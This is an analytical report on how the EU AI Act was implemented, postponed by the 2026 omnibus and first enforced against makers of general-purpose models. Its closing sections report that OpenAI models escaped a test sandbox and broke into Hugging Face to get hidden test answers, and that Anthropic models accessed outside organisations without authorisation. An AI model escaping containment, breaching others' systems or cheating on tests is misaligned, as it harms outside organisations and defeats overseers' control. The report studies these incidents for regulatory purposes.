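**Denmark** set an example in 2025 by passing a law that appointed its digital agency, its privacy authority and its court administration as authorities under the Act. But when the Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, the responsible ministry was still choosing who would supervise them. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that a bill to settle this lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real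 way to complain. The digital director of the main industry association said that companies cannot put off their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and need an authority to advise them.

### The bans and the training duty

The bans are the fairest early test of the Act because they do not depend on technical standards. Once the Commission published its guidelines in February 2025, the bans needed only authorities to enforce them.

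The bans were also unlikely to change much. Some of the banned practices, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour, were rare in Europe, and privacy law already restricted others. The ban on inferring employees' emotions is different because companies were already selling products that do this, including software that rates call-centre workers' moods from their voices. Makers now have to switch that function off for employees in the EU, except for medical or safety reasons. Some have probably done so, but nobody has counted them.

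An employer who kept using such software took little risk, because even after August 2025 most countries had no authority that could impose a fine. An employee could in principle rely on the ban in court, but only if they knew about the software and were willing to sue their employer. According to the European Commission, by November 2026 some governments were sharing experience at the AI Board of dealing with banned practices, so a few authorities had at least begun work, though the Commission's summary names no country or case.

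The training duty, which the Act calls AI literacy, has applied since the same day as the bans. It covers every company that makes AI systems or uses them at work. About one in five EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The Act requires a "sufficient" level of knowledge but no certificate, test or register, so an inspector would struggle to prove that a company had broken the duty. The Act's own list of fines does not cover it. The duty has probably led some companies to buy courses, but employers also train staff so that they use AI well, and the two motives are hard to separate.

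The evidence of an effect is better for the transparency duties. About 190 organisations had signed the code on labelling AI-generated content by the time the duties began to apply, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI, one of the signatories, attaches information about a file's origin to its images and hides a watermark in them, and it has extended both systems to audio. These systems are older than the code, so the law probably sped up labelling more than it caused it. Generators already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add marks that software can detect, so it is too early to check how many did.

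Companies signed even though many countries had nobody to check them. That makes sense for a company that sells the same product everywhere, because a single active authority can cause it trouble and labelling is fairly cheap. The high-risk rules will be far more expensive to follow, so it is much less certain that companies will respond to them in a similar way.

### Three years of waiting for standards

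The harmonised standards for high-risk systems are far behind schedule. Parliament's research service gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | They miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | They miss the new deadline |
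| October 2026 | They publish the first standard, on quality management |
| December 2026 | The other standards are still in development |

In November 2025, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the two bodies had announced exceptional measures to work faster. The first standard still took another year.

If the high-risk rules had started on the original date, 2 August 2026, companies would have had no standard to follow. The one that now exists covers only quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for testing and what records it keeps. It gives no method for measuring whether a program treats older applicants fairly. A standard gives companies a presumption of compliance only after the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal.

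The standards bodies were only partly responsible for the delay. The Commission sent its request for standards in May 2023, a month before Parliament adopted its position on the Act. The drafters did not know the agreed requirements until the deal of December 2023, and the Act came into force only eight months before their first deadline. They could do some work in advance, but the original timetable was unrealistic.

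### National AI laws, as help and as divergence

Some countries have used the laws that appoint their authorities and set penalties to add rules of their own.

Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the Act. He concludes that differences in enforcement now pose a greater challenge to the single market than differences in rules.

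Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, assigns enforcement of the AI Act and adds rules of its own. It makes the national cybersecurity agency the main market surveillance authority and leaves banks, insurers and financial markets to their existing supervisors. Among the added rules, spreading a harmful deepfake without the victim's consent is now a crime with a prison sentence of one to five years. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, and employers must tell workers when they use it on them. A company that already follows the Act therefore has to check Italian law as well. But the added rules mostly concern crime, family and employment, where countries keep much of their power, so they do not give an AI system conflicting technical requirements.

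The choice of authority could matter more. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications regulator. Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies and in July 2026 opened an AI Office to coordinate them and share technical expertise. In Hungary the market surveillance authority is the minister for enterprise development. This is an odd choice, because the Act requires authorities to work independently and without bias, and the minister's job is to help companies grow.

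Countries also disagree about how large a role privacy authorities should have. By July 2025, nine of the 14 countries whose plans Pinto could examine wanted their privacy authorities to supervise some AI systems, while Czechia, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left theirs out. The German draft justified this partly on the grounds that privacy authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights. Germany's privacy authorities called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". France, by contrast, planned to have its privacy authority supervise 15 areas of AI use.

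As a result, the maker of a single hiring program may deal with a cybersecurity agency in Rome, a network regulator in Bonn and a minister in Budapest, each with its own habits. A network regulator may first check whether the paperwork is in order, while a privacy authority may start with how the program treats applicants.

### A rejected applicant

Suppose a logistics company in Vienna uses a program to rank 400 applications for a planning job. The program ranks a 56-year-old planner 310th, and nobody at the company reads her CV. She suspects that the program was trained on the company's past hires, most of whom were under 35.

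This is close to the case the high-risk rules were written for. The table lists what has to exist before they can protect her.

| Step | What the Act provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The maker must look for bias in the training data and design the program for human oversight | Not in force until 2 December 2027 |
| Standard | A technical method for meeting the requirement | One on quality management; the others in development |
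| Conformity assessment | The maker checks the program itself and declares that it complies | No duty yet |
| Registration | The maker enters the program in a public EU database | No duty yet |
| Authority | A national body can demand documents and order corrections | In at least ten countries; none in Austria at the end of July |
| Complaint | Anyone can complain to the authority | Possible where an authority exists, but not yet about these requirements |

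She may not even learn that a program ranked her, because the employer's duty to tell her is also one of the high-risk rules.

Moving to Dublin would help her only a little. Ireland has authorities and an office to coordinate them, but they cannot enforce a requirement that does not apply yet. She also cannot use the complaint form that the Commission opened in August 2026, because it covers only matters that belong exclusively to the AI Office (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai).

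If she had applied to the city government instead, she would eventually have one more safeguard. Public bodies will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, and send the result to the market surveillance authority. That duty also starts on 2 December 2027. According to Uuk, the Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January.

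Older laws protect her today. EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring. Privacy law lets her ask what data the company holds about her and restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. If the company had also used software to read her emotions in a video interview, the ban would apply. But these protections all depend on her finding out what happened. The Act's documentation duties were meant to make it easier for authorities to find out.

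Job applicants will be in a better position in 2028, except those ranked by older programs. The Act largely exempts systems already in use when the rules start. Even a successful complaint would not get an applicant the job or any money.

### Privacy law against Clearview and OpenAI

The General Data Protection Regulation gives some idea of what national authorities can do about AI once they are set up. It has applied since May 2018, and data protection authorities have used it against AI companies several times.

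Clearview AI is an American company that copied billions of photos of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool to search them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed a €30.5 million fine in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, and none of the four authorities is known to have collected any of it. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law applies to it. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers because the fines had achieved so little.

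The AI Act bans what Clearview did, which was to build a face recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The maximum fine is higher than under privacy law, but that does not help if authorities cannot collect it. They can more easily fine Clearview's customers inside the EU. In 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 because officers had used Clearview's tool without permission. A public body cannot ignore a fine from its own country, and Clearview has less to gain from Europe without customers there.

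On 30 March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing among other things the lack of a legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and the absence of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after publishing more information about its use of data, giving people in Europe a form to object to that use, and adding an age question for Italian users.

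In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Within a month, Italy had got a product used by millions of people changed, but almost three years later it had no fine in force.

Fines alone are therefore a misleading measure of enforcement in both cases. The Clearview fines achieved little, while the OpenAI case ended without a fine but changed the product. The difference was probably that OpenAI wanted to stay in the Italian market. Most makers of hiring programs also need European employers as customers, so an authority that can order their product off the market has real power over them.

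Enforcement of privacy law also started faster. France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the law began to apply. But France had had a privacy authority since 1978, with experienced lawyers and inspectors, while most governments had no such institution for AI.

### Why so little has happened

Pinto gives three reasons why governments missed the deadline: disputes between ministries and agencies over who would get the new powers, slow parliaments, and politics. Such disputes lasted months in France. Luxembourg introduced its bill in December 2024 and had still not passed it in June 2026. Germany held an early election in 2025, and Denmark's second bill fell because of an election in 2026. The tight deadline explains part of the delay, but Denmark and Lithuania met it, appointing their authorities within the year that the Act allowed.

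The missing standards are a good explanation for the problems with the high-risk rules, which companies could hardly have followed with confidence in August 2026. They do not explain the weak enforcement of the bans or the missing authorities, because neither depends on standards.

Cost is a weak explanation for not appointing an authority, since the Commission estimates that even a large country would need only about 25 people. Qualified staff are harder to find than money, and a shortage will probably limit what the authorities can do once appointed. CMS doubts, for example, that most authorities could understand a high-risk system's source code, which the Act allows them to demand in some cases.

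The remaining explanation is political will. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article, based on more than 20 interviews, that blames the Act's slow start on worries about competitiveness as well as limited staff and budgets. Governments also had little to fear from being late. The Commission can take a country to court for failing to appoint an authority, but months after the deadline its page on the authorities still described this only as something it "may" do. By then it had also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so it was badly placed to press governments to meet deadlines. A government could help its AI companies by doing nothing, since they would then face less supervision than companies in Denmark or Italy.

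A lack of political will probably explains more of the delays than the other factors, because governments could have dealt with most of those. Several countries eventually appointed an existing regulator, which governments could have done on time with little effort, even if the regulator had few staff. The evidence is mostly indirect, though. No government has said that it delayed on purpose, and outsiders can't easily tell deliberate delay from an ordinary dispute between two ministries.

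Defenders of the Act reply that nobody can judge a law that is still coming into force. EU officials made a similar case to the broadcaster CGTN around the start of 2026, saying that countries and companies needed more time to adapt, while experts warned of "wonderful legislation without any effects" if enforcement failed (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #93*). The officials are right about the high-risk rules. Neither a hiring program that discriminates in December 2026 nor a lack of fines is evidence that those rules fail, because they do not apply yet.

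The reply does not work for the parts of the Act that already apply. The deadline for governments to designate authorities passed 16 months ago, and the bans took effect even earlier. If governments had been ready, people would by now have filed complaints, and authorities might have issued a first fine. The authorities' annual reports to the Commission should contain some of this information. Publishing them would be the easiest way to find out whether the bans have changed anything.

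## November 2025 to July 2026: a law to postpone the law

In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act. Four months later the Commission proposed a law, now called the AI omnibus, to postpone the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to start.

### The pressure for a delay

The push for postponement began as a general complaint about EU regulation. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, Draghi argued that accumulating rules raise costs for companies and keep new ones out of the market. Two months later the heads of government called for a "simplification revolution". In February 2025, the month it gave up on the AI liability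 directive, the Commission promised to reduce regulatory burdens. It then began to propose omnibus packages, each of which amends a group of existing laws to simplify them.

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked for the AI Act to be paused. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. In September Draghi proposed halting the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood.

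The United States objected too. Vice President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. But American pressure probably had less influence than complaints within Europe, because the omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to the large American developers.

The Commission also briefly consulted the public. Several business groups wanted new dates for the high-risk rules, while citizens and non-governmental organisations saw no need for new ones. Niestadt reports that small and medium-sized companies mostly asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law. By then the standards were already late, and the Commission could not have supplied the most important of those tools by August 2026.

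### A start date that depended on preparation

The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start after the Commission decided that enough support was available, which could be standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The rules would start six months after that decision for listed uses, such as hiring, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never made the decision, they would still start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

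For example, if the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the maker of a hiring program would have had to comply from 1 September. If it had waited until 1 September, the maker would have had only three months, because the latest date would have come before six months had passed.

This design corrected the main fault in the original timetable, under which the rules would start whether or not anyone had prepared for them. But the Council and Parliament both rejected it and replaced it with fixed start dates, set at the latest dates it had allowed. The governments said they wanted legal certainty. A company planning to redesign a product would have learned the start date only six or 12 months ahead, and could have disputed whether guidelines without standards were enough. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, had asked for the same fixed dates. Other industry groups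 preferred to link the start to standards, and the telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were ready.

Choosing fixed dates gave up only a small chance of an earlier start. Under the Commission's version, the rules for listed uses could have started before December 2027 only if the Commission had made its decision before June 2027, which was unlikely with a single standard published by December 2026. Neither version provided for standards still being missing on the last date.

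The Commission did not assess the proposal's impact because it considered the changes "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives worth comparing. Within four months, Parliament and the Council had both chosen an alternative to the Commission's version of the most important change.

It did estimate savings of €297–433 million. According to Niestadt, €223 million of this came from removing companies' duty to train staff who work with AI, and €68–204 million from the new timetable. So the largest saving was unrelated to the high-risk rules, and lawmakers later kept a weaker version of the training duty.

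### Two positions in two weeks

Cyprus, which held the presidency, treated the proposal as urgent. In February the governments responded to Cyprus's first compromise with 226 pages of comments, which moved the text away from the Commission's version, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. The ambassadors still endorsed a common position on 13 March. Agreeing on the postponement took the governments less than four months, compared with almost 20 for the original Act.

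The governments also changed other parts of the proposal, according to EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, a business chamber's copy of the Council's announcement. The Commission had wanted to end the duty to register systems that are on the high-risk list but that their makers consider exempt. The governments restored that duty, without which nobody outside a company would know that it had exempted its own system. They also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

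In Parliament, two committees approved a joint position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its text had the same two dates for the high-risk rules as the Council's and a similar ban on "nudifier" apps. The two texts differed most on products that already have their own safety laws.

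### The breakdown over machinery and medical devices

The AI Act sorts regulated products into two lists. For products on the first, which included machinery, medical devices, toys and lifts, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own safety law. For products on the second, such as aircraft, the requirements apply only once they are written into the product's own law.

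A factory robot might use AI to stop when a worker comes close. Under the original Act, its maker had to meet both the machinery law and the AI Act. With machinery on the second list, the maker would have to meet only the machinery law, including any AI requirements the Commission later added to it.

The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted only sector-specific laws to apply to products such as machinery and medical devices. Several governments and the centre-left opposed this. In late April the negotiators talked for hours but reached no deal and set no date for another meeting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

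Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but his coalition partners, the Social Democrats, disagreed. The day before the talks, their group in the German parliament wrote to its colleagues in the European Parliament, urging them to keep one set of rules for all sectors. The group warned that the changes would create gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones. This division within the coalition made it harder for Merz to insist.

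Business organisations argued that companies in already regulated sectors would face overlapping and possibly conflicting duties. The argument had some merit, since a maker would have had to check each requirement against two laws. But the Act already let companies add AI checks to their existing procedures for managing risk and quality. In the final law, which is on EUR-Lex, the lawmakers also wrote that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". That seems inconsistent with the exception they made for machinery in the same text.

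### How the August deadline shaped the bargaining

If the negotiators had failed, the original Act would have applied, an outcome few people on either side wanted. From 2 August 2026, the makers of hiring programs and other listed systems would have had to comply without standards and, in many countries, without an authority to ask for advice.

The deadline gave each side some leverage. Members who valued the Act's protections could accept the original date more easily than industry could, so supporters of a delay had to offer them something. The governments and Parliament had already restored some safeguards, and the ban on nudifier apps made it easier to defend the omnibus as more than deregulation. The centre-right could hold out for its demands on machinery because the other side also feared an unworkable law, but it risked losing the delay that its supporters in industry badly wanted.

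The negotiators also had to reach a deal well before the deadline, because lawyers and translators then had to prepare the text and both institutions had to vote on it. For the omnibus, these steps took 81 days. At that pace, any deal after 13 May would have come too late. The negotiators agreed on 7 May, little more than a week after the breakdown.

Machinery moved to the second list. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices, toys and lifts stayed on the first list. Where their own laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, the Commission can set aside the Act's matching requirements. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements, and Parliament or the Council can block its choices. Germany thus got its exception for one large industry, while the centre-left kept the rest under the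 Act, at least until the Commission decides how much the laws overlap.

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*. Opposition had hardly grown since March, but abstentions had risen more than sevenfold. Many members probably disliked something in the compromise but did not want to bring back the August date. The Council approved the deal on 29 June, just over seven months after the proposal, compared with an average of 17 months for laws agreed at first reading.

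The Official Journal published the law on 24 July, with little time to spare. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August, but the lawmakers cited urgency and shortened the wait to three days.

### What changed

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
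| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law, with AI requirements to be added |
| AI tools that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse images | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by generators already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
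| National sandboxes | Ready by 2 August 2026 | Ready by 2 August 2027 |
| Training staff who work with AI | Ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Take measures to support it; no guaranteed level |
| Listed systems that their makers consider exempt | Registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Chatbots and similar systems built by the maker of the underlying model | AI Office monitors them, alongside national authorities | AI Office alone, with exceptions |

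**The new ban** applies differently to makers and users. An app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs is illegal. A general image generator is illegal only if people can foreseeably get such images from it without much technical skill and its maker has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filters and a way to correct misuse. A company that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make such images. The ban does not cover cartoons, or edits that expose nothing more than the original picture did. MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reports that the governments also wanted police to be able to create artificial abuse images to infiltrate paedophile networks. The final law leaves room for this where national law allows it.

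The AI Office gained the most power. It now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as OpenAI's own chatbot. It is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee systems that one company builds on another's model, such as a small firm's hiring program that uses OpenAI's model. They also oversee AI in regulated products and AI used by police, border agencies, courts and banks. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

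This change partly makes up for the governments' delays, since supervision of the most widely used chatbots no longer depends on 27 national authorities, many of which are not in place. It also gives national authorities less influence over those products. If one of them suspects a violation, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The law requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

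The omnibus's smaller changes mostly help companies. Some relief that the Act gave to small and medium-sized firms, such as simpler documentation, now also covers somewhat larger ones. Makers and users of any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only makers of high-risk systems to do so. This could make discrimination easier to find, but more companies will hold such data.

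### Was the delay justified?

The best argument for the delay is the lack of standards. Without them, each company has to work out for itself how accurate a credit-scoring program must be or how to test it for bias. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but a firm with 20 employees may not be able to. SMEunited, an association of smaller businesses, therefore wanted standards and practical guidance in place before the rules applied. The Commission conceded that some costs might exceed its 2021 estimate of at most €10,000 per company.

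Competitiveness is a weaker argument. Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund point out that the Act can hardly explain why Europe lags in AI, because many of its provisions have not taken effect. They blame fragmented capital markets, energy costs and limited access to computing power, among other things. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* includes their study and a critique by Amnesty International, which called the Commission's proposals a rollback that would benefit business.

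Amnesty's most important objection concerns older systems, which the Act largely exempts. The omnibus moved the cut-off for this exemption along with the start date. Under the original timetable, a hiring program first sold in October 2026 would have had to meet the requirements. Now it is exempt as long as its maker makes no major changes to the design, and the maker can keep selling new copies. For some job applicants, the delay may therefore last far longer than 16 months. Public authorities are an exception, because their August 2030 deadline did not change.

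BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also opposed the delay, the lighter training duty and the wider use of sensitive data. Civil society groups and trade unions had asked the Commission in an open letter not to reopen the Act. They feared that doing so would set a precedent, with some reason. The Commission is already reviewing the combined effect of all the EU's digital laws. If standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to repeat the arguments they used in 2025. The lawmakers tried to prevent this by asking the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but they set no consequence if it fails.

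The delay also put companies that had prepared for the original deadline at a disadvantage. A maker that had tested and documented its program for August 2026 now competes until December 2027 with makers that have spent nothing on compliance. Its work is still useful because the requirements hardly changed, but the maker now has a good reason to wait the next time the EU sets a deadline.

Some postponement was probably unavoidable by November 2025, but it did not have to cover everything. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that a program is ranking them, so lawmakers could have kept simple duties like that one close to the original date. They could also have left the cut-off for older systems in August 2026 and given those systems extra time to comply. But Parliament voted in March, just over four months before the deadline, and much of that time was needed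 for translation and final votes. This left lawmakers little time to work out a more selective postponement.

### The data proposal left behind

On the same day in November 2025 the Commission published a companion proposal to amend the EU's privacy, data and cybersecurity laws. Its main change for AI companies would make it clearer that they can rely on "legitimate interest", instead of people's consent, to train models on personal data. The proposal would also narrow what counts as personal data. Italy's privacy authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023 partly on the ground that its training lacked a legal basis, so the change would take away some of the power that national regulators have actually used against AI companies.

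Lawmakers had no deadline for the data proposal. In April 2026 an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, predicted that it would follow a normal timetable while the AI omnibus went ahead. When Parliament gave the omnibus final approval in June, its announcement listed the data proposal as still in progress. At the average pace of a first reading, the proposal would pass in about April 2027. It could well take longer, because it changes rights people already have, whereas the AI omnibus mostly postponed duties that had not yet begun.

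## August to December 2026: the first enforcement against makers of the most capable models

The omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Makers of these models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). By early December 2026 the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, but it had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

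### A year of duties without fines

Most of the first enforcement concerns the heavier duties that Article 55 of the Act places on makers of models with systemic risk (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). These include testing the models, reducing the risks they pose, protecting the physical infrastructure behind them, and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers, including cyberattacks, people losing control of a model, large-scale manipulation, and incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

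For the first year the AI Office could ask companies about all this but not compel them to answer. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm earlier in 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to rely on Anthropic's offer of access. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen assured a member of Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

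### Who signed the code of practice

The code for general-purpose models describes how a company can meet its duties under the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all makers, and the one on safety and security is for makers of models with systemic risk.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European firms that probably make no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter applies to perhaps a third of the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only that chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

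A company that signs the code can use it as evidence of compliance. One that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a company that does not sign can also expect more requests for information and has to answer in more detail. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

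The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The advantages of signing put pressure on companies, but Meta stayed out and still sells in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic came under scrutiny even though both had signed the full code.

### From a request for documents to withdrawal

The Act gives the Commission four powers over makers of general-purpose models. Christoph describes the first three as increasingly severe steps, all backed by fines.

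| Power | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand technical documentation, test results and other records | To check whether a company complies |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can include source code | The information is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk |
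| Required measures (Article 93) | Order the company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The company breaks its duties, or the risk is serious |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company breaks a duty or obstructs the steps above |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The percentage is lower than under privacy law (4%) or the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (6%). But the Commission imposes these fines itself, so it does not have to wait for national authorities, many of which are not yet in place.

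For most companies, losing the European market would be worse than a fine. The threat of losing it is weaker against a company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The Commission can order the company to stop distributing the model, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it demands access or orders measures. If the company offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. A separate regulation sets the rules for evaluations and fine proceedings, including a company's right to see the file and reply to preliminary findings. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

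### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of cybersecurity skills, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to get the hidden answers to the test, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue had at first thought a leading AI lab was behind the attack because it was so sophisticated. OpenAI disclosed the break-in and called it unprecedented.

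On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office's new powers began two days later.

The incidents involved two of the dangers on the Commission's list, loss of control and cyber offence, but it was still unclear whether the law covered them.

### Does the Act cover a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. On this reading, the maker of an unreleased model has none of the duties in Article 55, however dangerous the model is. Lawyers raised this objection in October, and the New York Times had already described the incident as falling into a murky area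 for enforcement.

OpenAI's duties depend largely on whether it was testing a model that it had already released. The Next Web called one of the two models OpenAI's flagship, which suggests that customers were using it. If customers in the EU were using it, OpenAI already had all the duties in Article 55 for that model. Those duties include testing, and it would be strange if they did not also cover how safely the company runs the tests.

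For an unreleased model, the company has the better argument, though not an overwhelming one. Article 55 requires makers to assess possible risks from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission that a model will pass the computing threshold can also apply months before release. So lawmakers meant the law to cover some of what happens before release. A company could reply that the duty to assess development risks starts only when it releases the model, and that a notification does not cover safety.

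| Duty in Article 55 | How it might apply to the July incident | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including from development | OpenAI may have misjudged what its models could do or how well it had contained them | Testing before release is exempt |
| Report serious incidents | The break-in harmed another company | An unreleased model may not be covered |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | The test environment failed | The duty mainly concerns keeping outsiders out |

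The reporting duty is the easiest of the three to apply. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Reporting carries little legal risk for a company, because the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

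The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. That definition does not fit an escape well, even though Hugging Face's servers were outside the laboratory.

Both companies' break-ins came to light before the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models on 2 August. EU law generally does not allow a penalty for conduct that took place before the penalty applied. A fine would therefore probably have to be for a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment, or for misleading answers to the Commission's questions.

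The exemption made more sense when a failed test could harm only the laboratory that ran it. A model that can get onto the internet on its own can harm outsiders whether or not it is on sale. Regulators may also never hear of an escape that no outsider notices. The most useful tool the AI Office launched in August may therefore be its confidential whistleblower channel, which lets people who work with AI developers report possible violations.

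### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By early September, the Commission had sent its first requests for information to selected developers of the most advanced models. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had not asked every developer because it had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months.

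Christoph had suggested in May that the AI Office send requests to everyone who had signed the code, so that such questions became routine and gaps appeared early. The alternative was to wait for a specific failure. The Commission took a middle course by sending requests selectively, and it sent the next ones in response to the summer's incidents.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises the steps that followed in October:

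- On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Virkkunen told it that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.
- On 14 October Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". The other topics she named were outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.
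- The same day Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found these insufficient.

According to Uuk, the Commission also asked the two companies about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for escapes because a company that cannot follow what a model is doing may find out about a break-in only afterwards.

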